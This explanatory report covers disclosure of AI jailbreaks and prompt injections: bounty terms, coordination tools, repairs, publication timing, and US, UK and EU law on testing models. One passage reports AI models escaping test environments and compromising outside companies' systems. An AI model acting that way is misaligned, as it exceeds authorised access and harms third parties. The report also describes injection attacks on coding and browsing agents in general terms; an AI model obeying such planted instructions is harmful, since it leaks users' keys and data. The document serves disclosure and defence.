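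In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published the British government's advice on paid and unpaid programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses. The post appears on AISI's site as *From bugs to bypasses* and draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. According to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the two bodies want developers to have mature security management before they open such a programme, because developers without it may mishandle the reports.

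Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles for disclosure programmes. A developer should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them. The NCSC and AISI warn that triage can take a lot of work and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

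Easy reproduction matters more for AI than for most software. A triager who receives only a screenshot has to guess the earlier messages, the settings and the model version. If the finder can share the conversation under an identifier, the triager can run the same input repeatedly and count the successes. GitHub's staff at first failed to reproduce Guan's report, and they changed their minds only after he reverse-engineered their product. A less skilled finder would probably have had to give up.

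The triager must also judge severity, often without knowing where customers use the model. The same bypass might produce off-topic text from a furniture shop's assistant and leak keys from a coding agent. The NCSC and AISI leave how to judge severity as a research question. Assessors can disagree even when they use the established scoring system for software. Under version 3 of that system, GitHub Advisory Database gives the Gemini CLI advisory 10.0, while INCIBE gives the matching CVE entry 7.8.

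### Telling the other companies

Guan and his colleagues reported their technique to Google and GitHub themselves. A finder with less time or fewer contacts might have reported it only to Anthropic.

FLARE-AI is meant to reduce that work. The finder fills in one form and can choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. If the report names a model, the tool adds the relevant recipients. It sends the report through official email addresses or direct connections between computer systems, in a format that the recipients' software can read. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves. FLARE-AI does not store a central copy, so it does not create a collection of unfixed flaws that would attract thieves.

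Several organisations helped design the tool and have promised to connect to it, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports. In trials of early versions, security researchers reported real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option. Those trials could show whether the form was usable, but Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work. The tool also cannot make recipients act on the reports they receive.

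Some finders may not be allowed to tell a second company about a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of two bounty programs. Anthropic's model-safety bounty forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's places all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. They find it unclear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to another affected vendor. If not, accepting one company's bounty could leave its competitors' users exposed.

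Anthropic has shown that it can accept reports without such terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model within days of launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak, and that Anthropic then opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone may use the channel without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other vendors. The channel does not cover jailbreaks concerning biological or chemical weapons.

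Companies can also warn one another of flaws through an information-sharing agreement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how often they do, which would let outsiders judge whether it works.

There is a case for keeping the list of recipients short at first, because each one could leak the unfixed technique. But the list should include some companies besides the model's developer. A business with an email assistant built on the model may be able to withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail that afternoon, while the developer works out how to retrain the model. The business needs to know which action to restrict, but it does not need a working prompt.

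### What "fixed" can mean

A filter is often the quickest fix for a safeguard bypass, and on a hosted service it protects everyone at once. Retraining takes longer, but it changes how the model itself tends to respond and may cover a wider range of wordings. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and argue that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, companies need less secrecy before publication than Google's position implies.

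Reducing an agent's permissions limits the damage even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. If a code-review agent cannot access any keys, a successful injection cannot make it reveal them. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and blocking everything else. Anthropic instead blocked the one command he had used. He says another command gives the same result, although he did not attempt a full bypass after the change, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Google added system-prompt instructions but left its agent with the same tools.

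A warning in the documentation does not change the product. In its warning, Anthropic tells projects to use the tool only on trusted changes and recommends that a maintainer approve outsiders' contributions before the agent runs. This advice is sound, but it protects only the projects that read and follow it. A vendor that closes a report as "resolved" should say which of these measures it took and what an attacker can still do.

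Some AI flaws can be fixed quickly. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which could use a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers. It then combined the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

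OpenAI reported that repair time itself. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent body, confirms the collaboration and refers readers to OpenAI's account of the improvements. OpenAI probably did not act quickly only because CAISI is a government partner. Kevin Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that when Zenity, a private firm, disclosed an agent flaw to OpenAI on 4 June, OpenAI accepted it within a day and had fixed it by 8 June.

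OpenAI also had an easier repair. CAISI's attack depended on ordinary software vulnerabilities as well as on the hijacking, so OpenAI could stop it by closing those vulnerabilities, without making its model immune to prompt injection. It runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it for all users at once. Anthropic, Google and GitHub had agents that were meant to read strangers' text, often inside automated jobs that customers had set up themselves, and stricter limits might break those jobs. This explains some of the difference in the repairs but not the missing advisories, since a vendor can warn people before it has a complete fix.

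OpenAI's work with Britain's AISI, which began in May 2025, is a better example of how to repair jailbreaks. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI unusual access, including the reasoning of the systems that monitored conversations and versions of the model without some of its safeguards. It also switched off the account bans that would have stopped an ordinary attacker.

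AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. By the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one. OpenAI made the attacks harder to develop and easier to detect, and it is reasonable to call that "fixed" if the company plainly says that this is what it means.

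A fix may not carry over to the next model. Training a new version changes the model that earlier training had taught to refuse, and a filter tuned to the old model's answers may work less well on the new one's. Developers therefore need to keep a record of reported techniques and retry them on each new version. OpenAI did something like this when it tested its monitoring systems against the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found.

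A developer needs to run an old technique about 300 times to rule out a success rate above 1 per cent with reasonable confidence. Retesting 50 techniques would therefore take 15,000 runs for every new version. That is practical if software can judge the answers, but judging them by hand would be very tedious.

Reports of flaws in open-weight models are even harder to coordinate. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies or force their owners to update. People may also have trained their own versions that still contain the flaw. A company that offers the model as a service can filter its answers and restrict its tools, but someone who wants the dangerous output can keep using an old copy. There may never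 be a date on which a fix protects everyone, so a coordinator can only delay publication long enough for responsible operators to add their own protections.

### When to publish

When many companies share a flaw and publication has to wait until all of them have fixed it, a single careless company can keep everyone's users uninformed. Google's Project Zero found that vendors fixed about 85 per cent of the vulnerabilities it reported within 90 days. If AI developers did equally well and worked independently, the chance that all of them met the deadline would be about 61 per cent for three developers and 38 per cent for six.

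Waiting also protects people less if others are likely to find the same technique. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone with bad intent discovers it independently, the chance is about 26 per cent over 30 days and 60 per cent over 90. The real rate is unknown, but it may be high for simple jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques.

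The main argument for delay is that a published jailbreak may be ready to use as an attack, and publishing the prompt early has little defensive value because the public can do nothing to protect itself from someone else's conversation with a chatbot. With Comment and Control, however, projects could have protected themselves as soon as they heard of the danger, by requiring approval for outsiders' changes or taking away the agent's keys. Because there was no advisory for months, they lost a chance to do so.

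It makes sense, then, to publish in stages. Users who can protect themselves should get an early warning that lists the affected versions and the permissions to remove, even if the repair is incomplete. The finder can publish a general account of the flaw on a fixed date, so that no vendor can postpone it indefinitely. Working prompts and dangerous answers can stay private for as long as they remain useful to attackers. Other researchers cannot check a claim without this evidence, but an independent tester who sees the full material could confirm it. If the technique is very simple, even a general description may give it away. This problem has no neat solution, and the finder may have to leave out more than they would like.

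Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division in the four measures they ask developers to adopt now:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable period. They should also allow reports to governments and to other affected developers.
- Developers should publish the standard by which they grade severity, in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply it, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
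- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover a wide range of harms, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and methods of repair.

Later they want a third party, modeled on CERT/CC, to take over much of the coordination. It would grade reports by a common standard and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that the developers support, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take.

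The first four measures are modest, and Anthropic's cyber channel already follows some of them. The third party is a bigger step. It would depend on funding from the companies it graded, and it would hold the material that an attacker wants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also have it verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. That would help keep dangerous details among known people but shut out finders who need anonymity, which FLARE-AI allows. The organisation could accept an anonymous first report and require identification only before it shared anything sensitive in return.

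### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires some vendor notifications. As adopted in 2024, it covers software and hardware sold in the EU and the remote services those products need to function. The act is more likely to cover a coding tool that customers install than a chatbot that exists only as a website.

The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to the designated national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. The manufacturer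 must also inform affected users.

These duties apply when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability. A researcher's demonstration does not trigger them, so they would not by themselves have obliged anyone to announce Comment and Control. The Act's wider requirements, due to apply from 11 December 2027, will oblige manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and to publish information about vulnerabilities once a security update is available. Because the duty to publish begins with the update, it is poorly suited to a flaw that the vendor calls a limitation of its architecture and never fully repairs.

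The EU's AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. FLARE-AI does not prepare filings for either law, and Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination rather than compliance. A company that receives a report through FLARE-AI must still work out what it has to tell the regulator.

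## When testing an AI system breaks the law

A finder can break the law while testing a system, even before finding a flaw to report. Laws against hacking usually depend on authorisation, meaning permission to access or test a system, and a good motive often makes no difference. The woman with the photo viewer faced little risk under these laws because she ran the program on her own computer. But a chatbot's model usually runs on a company's servers, so testing it means using someone else's computer.

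### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main hacking statute in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A person commits its most important offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information. The offence covers at least every computer connected to the internet, including the servers behind a chatbot. Punishments range from a fine to ten years in prison.

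Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), courts ask whether the person meant to get in, and generally do not require intent to cause harm (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*). Someone who guesses a password to warn the owner therefore has the necessary intent, just as a thief would.

It is a separate offence to knowingly send a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer, even one the sender is allowed to use. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts have generally held that leaking a secret is not damage, because the data is still intact and usable. Related offences cover people who had no authorisation at all and caused damage recklessly or unintentionally.

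Victims can also sue. They normally have to show a loss of at least $5,000, but this can include the cost of investigating and responding to the offence. A company that puts several engineers on the problem for a week could easily reach that figure.

### What *Van Buren* settled

For years American courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. The question matters for AI because most people who test a chatbot have an account and are allowed to use it.

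The Supreme Court case *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant. An acquaintance who was working with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database, and he did so with his own valid login. Department policy allowed searches only for police work, so the government argued that he had exceeded his authorised access. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

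The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Under the statute, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain", and the two sides disagreed about the word "so". The government thought it covered any explicit limit on the circumstances in which the person may obtain the information. An employee could then lawfully open a file to prepare for a meeting, but commit a crime by opening it to help with a job application. The majority thought "so" referred only to obtaining the information by using a computer that the person may access. On that reading, an employee commits an offence under this provision by getting into a folder that is closed to them, but not by opening a folder they are allowed into for a bad reason.

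The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot access a system, or a particular area within it. They also said that under the government's reading, anyone who read the news on an office computer against company rules, or used a pseudonym on Facebook, could be a criminal.

In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or whether a contract or written policy is enough. Suppose an office gives all its staff technical access to the payroll folder but forbids everyone except the accountants from ever opening it. A curious salesman who looks inside has passed a closed gate only if written rules count. An AI company's rule against extracting a model's hidden instructions raises the same question.

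### The 2022 charging policy

The Department of Justice has largely answered that question for federal prosecutors in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of its manual last updated in May 2022. They may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as files, accounts or databases. The defendant must have had access to some areas, been unconditionally barred from others, and entered a forbidden area knowing the facts that made this unauthorised.

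Breaching a public website's terms of service is not enough for a charge. Prosecutors are also not allowed to argue that users automatically lost permission when they broke a rule, for instance by registering under a pseudonym. But a company can expressly withdraw permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter. Once the user has received and understood the letter, the Department of Justice will treat any further access as unauthorised.

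Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Looking for flaws to extort the computer's owner does not qualify.

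This definition fits some AI research badly. A person who checks whether a hiring model discriminates against older applicants is not obviously looking for a security flaw. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, asked the department how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, 2026). This gap matters more when a test involves getting past a login or some other barrier. Someone who tests for bias through their own account usually has authorisation already and doesn't need the exception.

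The policy is only guidance for federal prosecutors. A defendant cannot enforce it in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress. According to *Policy Pulse*, it was still in force in May 2026 but did not bind courts, people bringing civil suits or the states. *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warned that researchers might still face civil liability. States have their own hacking laws, and Albert and colleagues describe California's as very similar to the federal one. So even when federal prosecutors would not charge a researcher, a company can sue and a state prosecutor can bring charges.

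### Whether a prompt can be a break-in

Albert and colleagues found little case law on whether a prompt in plain English can violate the Act. They count jailbreaks as a form of "direct prompt injection", and they consider attacks that only extract information separately from those that also disrupt or alter the system.

The simplest case is someone with no right to use the system, such as a person with a stolen login. They commit the offence as soon as they obtain any information by prompting the model, even if their intentions are good.

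Most testers have their own accounts, and for them the question is whether they have reached an area that is closed to them. The Supreme Court's examples were files, folders and databases, which are hard to match to the parts of a language model. Suppose a customer persuades the furniture shop's assistant to print its hidden instructions. He typed into the same box as every other customer. Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two answers:

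- In some passages the majority wrote about entering a part of a computer. The customer has entered nothing new. He is like a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret.
- In other passages the majority wrote about obtaining information from areas that are off limits. The customer may have done this even though he never left the chat window, particularly if a safety filter or an earlier instruction is enough to put the information off limits.

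They conclude that there is a reasonable but not definitive case for liability. They also suggest that courts might see a language model as a powerful database with no separate areas, which they think would widen liability. That view could just as easily narrow liability, because a user who is allowed into the only area cannot enter one that is off-limits.

*When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that the code restricting what a model may produce is a gate, and that anyone who deliberately gets round it accesses the computer without authorisation. Kilovaty compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on website databases that the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. He argues that the user still obtains information from the computer even though the model composes its answer on the spot.

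The comparison with SQL injection is convincing when a prompt extracts a stranger's email, because the email already existed somewhere closed to the attacker. It is much weaker when a user jailbreaks a model into naming the murderer in a detective novel, because the model writes that sentence for the user and it is hard to say which closed area it came from. Kilovaty may be right that the user has obtained information, but the law also requires that the user lacked authorisation to obtain it.

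Kilovaty also acknowledges that, in Kerr's view, getting around code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". A filter that fails whenever someone rewords the question looks like a speed bump. However, prosecutors do not need an impenetrable barrier. Under the Justice Department's policy, even a failed attempt to keep people out can help prove that the defendant knew access was not allowed.

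Indirect injections raise a different problem, because the victim's own assistant opens the mail and the attacker may never touch the victim's system. Albert and colleagues point out that the assistant's user had permission to access the system and meant no harm. A court could treat the user as the attacker's unwitting tool, but that would be a new legal theory. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article in a policy review, Khanna argues that such attacks fall into a gap in the law. He proposes extending "exceeds authorized access" to anyone who makes an authorised system act outside its user's aims. That change would also cover researchers who demonstrate the attack, unless Congress added a good-faith exception.

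The table summarises the conclusions of Albert and colleagues for testers who are allowed to use the system.

| Type of attack | Obtaining information without permission | Intentionally causing damage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, extracts information only | Possible; depends on what counts as a closed area | Unlikely, because disclosure alone is not damage |
| Indirect, extracts information only | Less likely, because an innocent user does the accessing | Unlikely, for the same reason |
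| Direct, disrupts or alters the system | Possible if the tester also obtains information | Likely if it interrupts the service or lastingly worsens answers for others |
| Indirect, disrupts or alters the system | Uncertain; depends on a novel theory | Possible, but intent is harder to prove |

AI testers usually pay too little attention to the damage offence. An appeals court found that a trade union had caused damage by sending a company so many emails that its staff had trouble using their email. A tester who runs thousands of automated prompts to measure a rare failure could similarly slow a small service. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the tester intended the damage, but limiting the rate of testing and stopping at the first sign of trouble is sensible.

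Lasting changes to a model are harder to assess. If a model starts giving biased answers after an attack, its developer may struggle to show that the attack caused them, because models also develop behaviour that nobody intended.

A defendant could also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority tried to use the damage offence against students who planned a conference talk about riding the subway for free. The judge suggested that the authority was reading the Act too broadly, but the parties settled before he could write an opinion. Albert and colleagues think a court might hesitate to punish someone for typing an English sentence, but it could also decide that a prompt works like computer code, which the government has more freedom to restrict. Researchers would be unwise to plan their work around this defence.

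### Copyright law and the 2024 petition

American researchers also have to consider section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress considers exemptions, with advice from the Copyright Office. Security research already has one. In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for another for research on AI trustworthiness, which includes testing for discrimination, inaccuracy and other failures outside security. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection.

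The Librarian refused, but partly for a reason that helps researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Copyright Office saw no need for an exemption where section 1201 did not apply in the first place, and that it named three common techniques that do not, by themselves, break the section:

- using prompt injections or jailbreaks to get past a model's guardrails;
- creating a new account after a company has banned or suspended the old one because of the research;
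- getting round rate limits, which restrict how often someone can repeat an action.

The Center's account celebrates the role of the Hacking Policy Council, which asked for this clarification, so it is not neutral, but it describes the limits openly. A researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the office's view, though an exemption would have given firmer protection. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model for bias may still violate the section, because the existing exemption is for security research. The office's view also has no effect on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

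According to *Policy Pulse*, researchers will ask again in the tenth round, which will probably open in October 2027. That date may be too late to take part. The Copyright Office issued its eighth-round recommendation in October 2021, so on a three-year cycle the tenth round would end around October 2027. Supporters should confirm the timetable with the office and prepare their evidence well before then.

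### Terms of service

AI companies' terms often forbid users from bypassing safeguards, extracting hidden instructions or sending automated requests. A user who does these things may have broken a contract, which is different from committing a crime. The company can close the account and could sue for breach of contract, although it might struggle to show that one person's jailbreak had cost it anything.

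Companies sometimes use the language of crime to describe violations of their terms. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against it that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts that violated its terms. OpenAI was not bringing a hacking claim, but a researcher without a newspaper's lawyers could well be alarmed by a letter that used the word.

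A company's terms of service can still matter in a hacking case. The Supreme Court has not ruled out that a contract can limit which parts of a system a person may access, so a company could argue in a civil suit that its terms put part of the system off limits. Terms can also help a researcher if they expressly permit testing. A company can promise not to sue over research that follows certain rules, but that promise does not bind federal or state prosecutors.

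### Britain, Belgium and Portugal

Britain's equivalent of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* complains that both statutes criminalise unauthorised access with little regard for intent. The campaign wants Parliament to add a statutory defence. A court would consider whether the benefits of the person's actions outweighed the harm, whether the actions were proportionate, what the person intended, and whether they were competent to carry them out.

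A defence of this kind would be stronger than the American policy because a prosecutor could not withdraw it, but it would be less predictable than a fixed list of permitted acts. A researcher who opened one record to confirm a leak could make a good case that this was proportionate, while one who downloaded 10,000 records could not. Many people would fall between the two and would not know until trial whether the defence covered them. Self-taught finders might also struggle to meet the competence test. According to *Policy Pulse*, Britain still had no such defence in May 2026.

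The CyberUp Campaign lists Belgium, Portugal, Australia, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta and the United States as places that already protect researchers. The list shows that Britain is behind, but it groups very different protections together, since the American one is mainly a promise about federal charges. *Policy Pulse*, which reports the list, does not give the Belgian or Portuguese conditions that determine whether a particular test is lawful. A finder should check the statute itself for how soon and to whom they must report, which techniques they may use, whether they may accept a reward, and whether they need permission to publish.

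A finder may also have to comply with more than one country's laws. Someone in Lisbon who tests an American company's chatbot may be using computers in the United States, and a defence under Portuguese law would not bind an American court.

### Sexual imagery of children

An AI company can authorise a researcher to use its servers, but it cannot authorise them to break laws against sexual imagery of children. If a model produces such imagery, making, possessing or sending it may be a crime, whoever owns the computer. The Justice Department's good-faith policy doesn't help either, because it applies only to charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

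Longpre and colleagues call these "strict-liability" cases, meaning that a person can be guilty without having intended any wrong, so good faith may be no defence. The exact rules differ between countries, but AI testing creates a particular danger under any of them, because the obvious way to find out whether an image model will refuse to make an illegal image is to ask it for one. If the safeguard fails, the tester has caused an illegal image to exist and may now possess it.

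Finders get little guidance about this. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave any.

An independent finder should therefore not test for this flaw. Anyone who comes across such an image by accident should stop, avoid taking screenshots or forwarding the image to the vendor, and describe what happened in words to the authority that handles these reports in their country. That authority or a lawyer can advise on any copy already on the device.

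Developers still need to know whether their models can produce this material. A law authorising specific testers suits this problem better than a good-faith defence, because the government can decide who may test, and under what controls, before anyone generates an image. It would have to change the criminal law on the images themselves, and it would not protect unauthorised testers, however careful they were.

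### Three acts

Suppose a woman uses her own ordinary account to jailbreak a chatbot and gets it to reveal the ending of a detective novel. She has probably broken the company's terms and could lose her account. The Copyright Office does not think this conduct violates section 1201. Under the Justice Department's policy, a federal hacking charge would be very hard to bring, because she stayed in her own account and no file or database was closed to her. Kilovaty's argument gives the company some basis for a civil claim, but it is the weaker reading of *Van Buren*. Her position would be worse if she had used someone else's login, disrupted the service, or obtained output that is itself illegal.

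A man who hides text in an email to make a stranger's AI assistant send him the stranger's messages faces much more legal risk. When the Department of Justice announced its policy, it said it would still prosecute, for example, a person who is allowed to use one email account but knowingly gets into other users' emails. The man could argue that the assistant accessed the messages, and the legal gap Khanna describes may be real. But a researcher would be foolish to rely on it, since the man intended the result and a court may not care that he used an assistant to get it. The stranger and the email company could also sue him.

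He could show the same flaw much more safely using two accounts of his own. That test involves no stranger's data and fits the good-faith definition because he has designed it to avoid harm. If real data appears unexpectedly, he should stop and report it.

Permission from one company also does not cover another company's computers. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had compromised three companies during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a company could be liable for recklessly causing damage if it deliberately disables a model's guardrails but leaves it connected to outside networks. An independent tester who lets an agent act freely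 on the open web runs a similar risk on a smaller scale. Courts are still working out how the Act applies to agents that act for a user. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, has written about one such dispute, between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, in a federal appeals court.

Evading an account ban can create legal risk. Suppose a company suspends a researcher's account after a series of jailbreaks, and she opens another. According to the Copyright Office, this alone does not violate section 1201. Whether it violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may depend on what the company told her. If she received an automatic notice that one account was suspended, she could argue that she may still register again like any other member of the public. If she received a personal letter forbidding her to use the service at all, the company has probably withdrawn her authorisation, and federal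 prosecutors could treat any later use as unauthorised access.

How she opens the second account also affects her legal risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that researchers now think of their legal risks as mostly civil and overlook the criminal laws on wire fraud and identity theft. A made-up username is unlikely to interest a prosecutor. But using another person's identity documents to pass a check, or lying to get paid access for free, could create a fraud risk she did not face when she was only jailbreaking the model. Appealing against the ban or asking the company for written permission to continue is safer, although it lets the company delay her work.

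## What a company's safe harbour promises

A company can give researchers written permission before anyone asks for it. A legal safe harbour is a commitment not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the company's stated rules. A technical safe harbour is a commitment not to suspend or restrict accounts for such research, or to restore them on appeal. A company can offer the first without the second, so a researcher who is protected from legal action may still lose the account she needs for her work.

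### The parts of a clause

Meta's *Terms & conditions* for its bug bounty contain a fairly complete legal safe harbour. Meta authorises people to test the products it lists as in scope and says this counts as authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also promises not to sue them, complain to the police, or bring copyright claims over bypassed technical protections.

Meta's authorisation may protect a researcher more than its promise not to sue. Liability under the Act depends on whether the person had permission, so a researcher with Meta's authorisation can argue that she broke no law. A promise alone only removes the company as a possible opponent. Neither binds a prosecutor, although a prosecutor would find it awkward to call access unauthorised when the computer's owner had authorised it.

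Meta's permission does not cover deliberately opening company data or another person's account without consent. Researchers must test on their own accounts, on test accounts, or on accounts whose owners have agreed in writing. If they come across someone else's data by accident, they must stop, tell Meta what they saw and delete it. They must also give Meta reasonable time to fix a flaw before they publish.

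Most of these duties are easy to accept, but one fits AI badly. Meta does not let researchers exploit a flaw to demonstrate additional risk, such as the exposure of sensitive company data. The severity of a prompt injection in an AI agent depends largely on what the agent can access. Anthropic asked Aonan Guan whether his injection could also steal keys, and raised the flaw's severity score after he showed that it could. Under a rule like Meta's, a researcher should get permission before demonstrating that further risk.

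Meta's promise not to sue applies only if Meta decides "in its sole discretion" that the researcher has complied with the terms in all respects. Meta adds that it will not take legal action over clear accidental or good-faith violations. In a serious dispute, though, Meta would still decide whether its own promise prevented it from suing. Meta understandably wants this power because a thief could steal data, then file a bug report and claim protection. A published definition of good faith that a court could apply would also deny the thief protection.

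Meta's ordinary terms of service still apply, but Meta waives any restriction in them that conflicts with its bounty rules, only for security research. Without a waiver, the bounty rules could authorise a test that the terms of service forbid.

If somebody else sues the researcher and Meta has determined that she complied, Meta will tell the court or the public that it had authorised her actions. Its statement is useful evidence, but Meta does not promise to pay for her defence and cannot stop the other party from suing.

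### The 2024 proposal

Clauses like Meta's grew out of ordinary security research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed extending them to AI safety research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Shayne Longpre, the lead author, later worked on the FLARE-AI reporting tool.

The paper reviews the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven had rules on acceptable use, but none had a full legal safe harbour for research beyond security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected security research. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of the new wording was still unclear. Cohere had no safe harbour, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks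 if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

The developers were also vague about enforcement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in much detail how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users a reasonably detailed justification for blocking a prompt, and the reviewers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A researcher suspended by Google or Anthropic therefore had no published way to contest the decision.

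Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe only one case, in which an artist investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses also made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

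This is weak evidence of how often companies suspend researchers. Readers cannot check the anonymous cases, and Reid Southen, who published the Midjourney findings, co-wrote the paper. It does establish that the risk is real, and researchers can be put off by that risk without knowing the exact rate.

The paper's account of how this fear affects research comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers chose milder subjects, such as text instead of offensive images, because they did not know how a company would react. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Much of the work concentrated on OpenAI's widely used models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without risking the loss of an account. Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample leaves out people who were deterred from doing the research, so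 it may understate the problem.

They ask companies for two voluntary commitments. The legal one resembles Meta's clause, but it covers any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks and biased answers. The company is also not the sole judge of good faith. Researchers would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. They would also accept the usual duties of security research, such as reporting promptly and keeping details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

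Under the technical commitment, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts for research that follows its disclosure rules. It would not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. If it suspended a researcher's account by mistake, it would offer a transparent appeal and restore access.

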